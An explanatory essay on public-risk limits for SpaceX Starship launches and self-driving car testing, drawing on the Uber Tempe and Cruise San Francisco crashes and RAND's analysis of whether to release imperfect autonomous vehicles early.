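SpaceX wants to raise its limit in South Texas from 25 Starship launches a year to 100, and within several years to 456. Under the plan in the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), launches in the busiest phase would take place only from Monday to Friday, an average of nearly two each weekday. The environmental review is at an early stage, and public comments are due by 7 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026).

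The casualty limits apply to each launch separately, and the FAA sets no yearly total. If every launch only just met the limit for the public as a whole, there would be an average of one casualty every 400 years at 25 launches a year, and one every 22 years at 456. At the higher rate, a resident who faced the one-in-a-million individual limit at every launch would have about a one-in-2,200 chance of death or serious injury each year. The real risks may be much lower and should fall as Starship becomes more reliable, but neighbours have reason to care about the yearly total.

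Keeping aircraft away would also become much more disruptive. If each launch affected 175 flights, as the FAA expected in May 2025, 456 launches a year would affect about 80,000 flights. The FAA could close less airspace for a more reliable rocket, but it would first have to accept the evidence of that reliability.

### Why a street cannot be a launch range

A city can't empty its streets whenever a self-driving car goes out. The rocket limit wouldn't help either, because ordinary drives are too short to reach it. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles. If the limit were one expected crash of this kind per 10,000 drives, a human driver would reach it only on a drive of about 480 miles, and a Waymo car, at the company's recorded rate, only on a drive of about 9,000 miles.

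It is fairer to compare the car's danger with that of the driving it replaces. A driverless taxi ride may replace a trip with a human driver, which could make the street safer. A test car circling the block replaces no other trip, so all its crash risk is extra.

Developers try to limit this extra risk with a trained driver who can take over. In the mailing-list discussion *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Grazebrook (2016), an Airbus engineer giving a personal opinion, asked whether realistic road tests endanger the public as much as a closely monitored release would. If they do, Grazebrook saw little reason to spend so much on test cars. An attentive driver should make the test safer, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help.

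### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was roughly 360 feet away at that point, travelling at about 45 miles per hour, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 100 feet.

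The software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never correctly predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, and left such braking to the operator.

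Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with that system on, the car avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB called this distraction the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining one. Arizona had not required developers to explain how they would manage these risks. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor. But pedestrians do cross outside crosswalks, and a system meant for city streets has to be designed for that.

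Uber suspended its road tests and later put a second operator back in the cars, monitored the operators in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak support for learning from failure, because Uber's engineers could have discovered the problem without a death by pushing a bicycle, or a dummy with one, across a test track.

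Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The test car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. By then, Uber had sold its self-driving business to Aurora.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise crash involved a more unusual situation, which testers might more easily have missed. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour, before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

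Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible. A human driver would probably have got out to look for the pedestrian before moving the car, but the taxi had nobody aboard, and its software had lost track of her. In its recall notice for 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, so its testing could easily have missed the problem.

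Cruise then failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. The California DMV said the video it saw the next day ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of its cars' safety. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play regulators the full video, but that connection problems had interfered and nobody had pointed out the dragging.

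Cruise had also left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service soon afterwards.

The case for staged driving depends on someone restricting the cars when they perform badly. Because of the omission, California could not do that properly until it learned about the second movement, and other developers could not check their own cars for the same fault.

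### The case against waiting

Human drivers were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year when Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked in 2016 how many more would die if the country waited for perfect self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* recounts his question, which two RAND researchers tried to answer.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over about 30 years, waiting never produced fewer deaths,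 and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A car that is 10% safer prevents some deaths from its first day on the road, and the rest of the gain comes from learning. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* attributes the lives saved to putting cars on the road sooner and "allowing them to improve quicker".

A simplified example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving, and self-driving cars could take over a tenth of it. If regulators wait, cars that are 80% safer than human drivers arrive after five years and then save 3,200 lives a year. The table shows what would happen if regulators instead allowed an earlier version now. The last column shows how likely a public backlash would have to be to cancel the gain from early release, if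 the backlash kept the better cars off the road for five years and so led to 16,000 more deaths.

| Early version compared with human drivers | Effect on the better cars | Lives saved in the first five years | Chance of backlash that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | None | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| 10% safer | Arrive a year sooner | 4,800 | 30% |
| 10% more dangerous | None | −2,000 | No gain to cancel |
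| 10% more dangerous | Arrive a year sooner | 1,600 | 10% |

The last row is uncomfortable because it suggests that a count of lives could justify releasing cars that are worse than human drivers, if learning on the road speeds up improvement enough. Kalra and Groves did not propose this, but anyone who relies heavily on the benefits of learning has to explain why it would be wrong.

One answer is that the people harmed are not the people helped. Herzberg gained nothing from the software Uber wrote after her death. Risk can also shift from one group to another even as total deaths fall. If self-driving cars prevented 1,000 deaths among people in vehicles but caused 200 more among pedestrians, they would save 800 lives on balance, but pedestrians could reasonably object. The Gain & Guard Rule would require self-driving cars to be no worse than human drivers in every operational design domain,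 and a regulator could set a similar minimum for each group of road users.

Supporters of early release can reply that nobody on the street consented to the risk from human drivers either, including drunk drivers, and that delay leaves some strangers to die in crashes that a safer car would have avoided. This reply is strong if the car is safer for the people around it, but much weaker for a development car whose safety nobody has established.

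The danger of a backlash is harder to judge. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco badly damaged Uber's and Cruise's programmes, though cost and competition also contributed to General Motors' decision to leave the taxi business. Waymo later expanded to many more cities. So far, bad crashes have set back the companies responsible much more than the technology. A fault that killed several people at once, or one shared by the whole industry, could have a larger effect.

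### Which facts favour waiting

RAND's comparison starts from a car that is already 10% safer than human drivers, but in practice a regulator would not know this. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles, and a 10% reduction would take several times as many. If the early version is equally likely to be 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, its expected direct benefit is zero, and the case for releasing it depends entirely on what engineers would learn.

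Waiting to test on public roads is safer if developers can learn the same things without exposing strangers to risk. Uber could have learned that way that its software made no allowance for jaywalkers. It is less clear that Cruise could have learned the lessons of its crash that way, although engineers could have tested whether the car noticed a person trapped underneath it. Early driving on public roads is more useful when the remaining faults come from rare combinations of circumstances that neither a test track nor a simulator is likely to include.

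Fleet size matters too, because engineers can learn a lot from relatively few cars. Waymo's cars drive about 100 million miles a year, so a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would show up about ten times a year. If self-driving cars covered a tenth of all American mileage, the same fault would appear about 32,000 times a year. A developer that is still finding such faults can keep its fleet small and still learn most of what it would from a larger one. Once injury data show that the cars are much safer than human drivers, including for pedestrians and cyclists, keeping the fleet small leads to deaths that a larger fleet would prevent.
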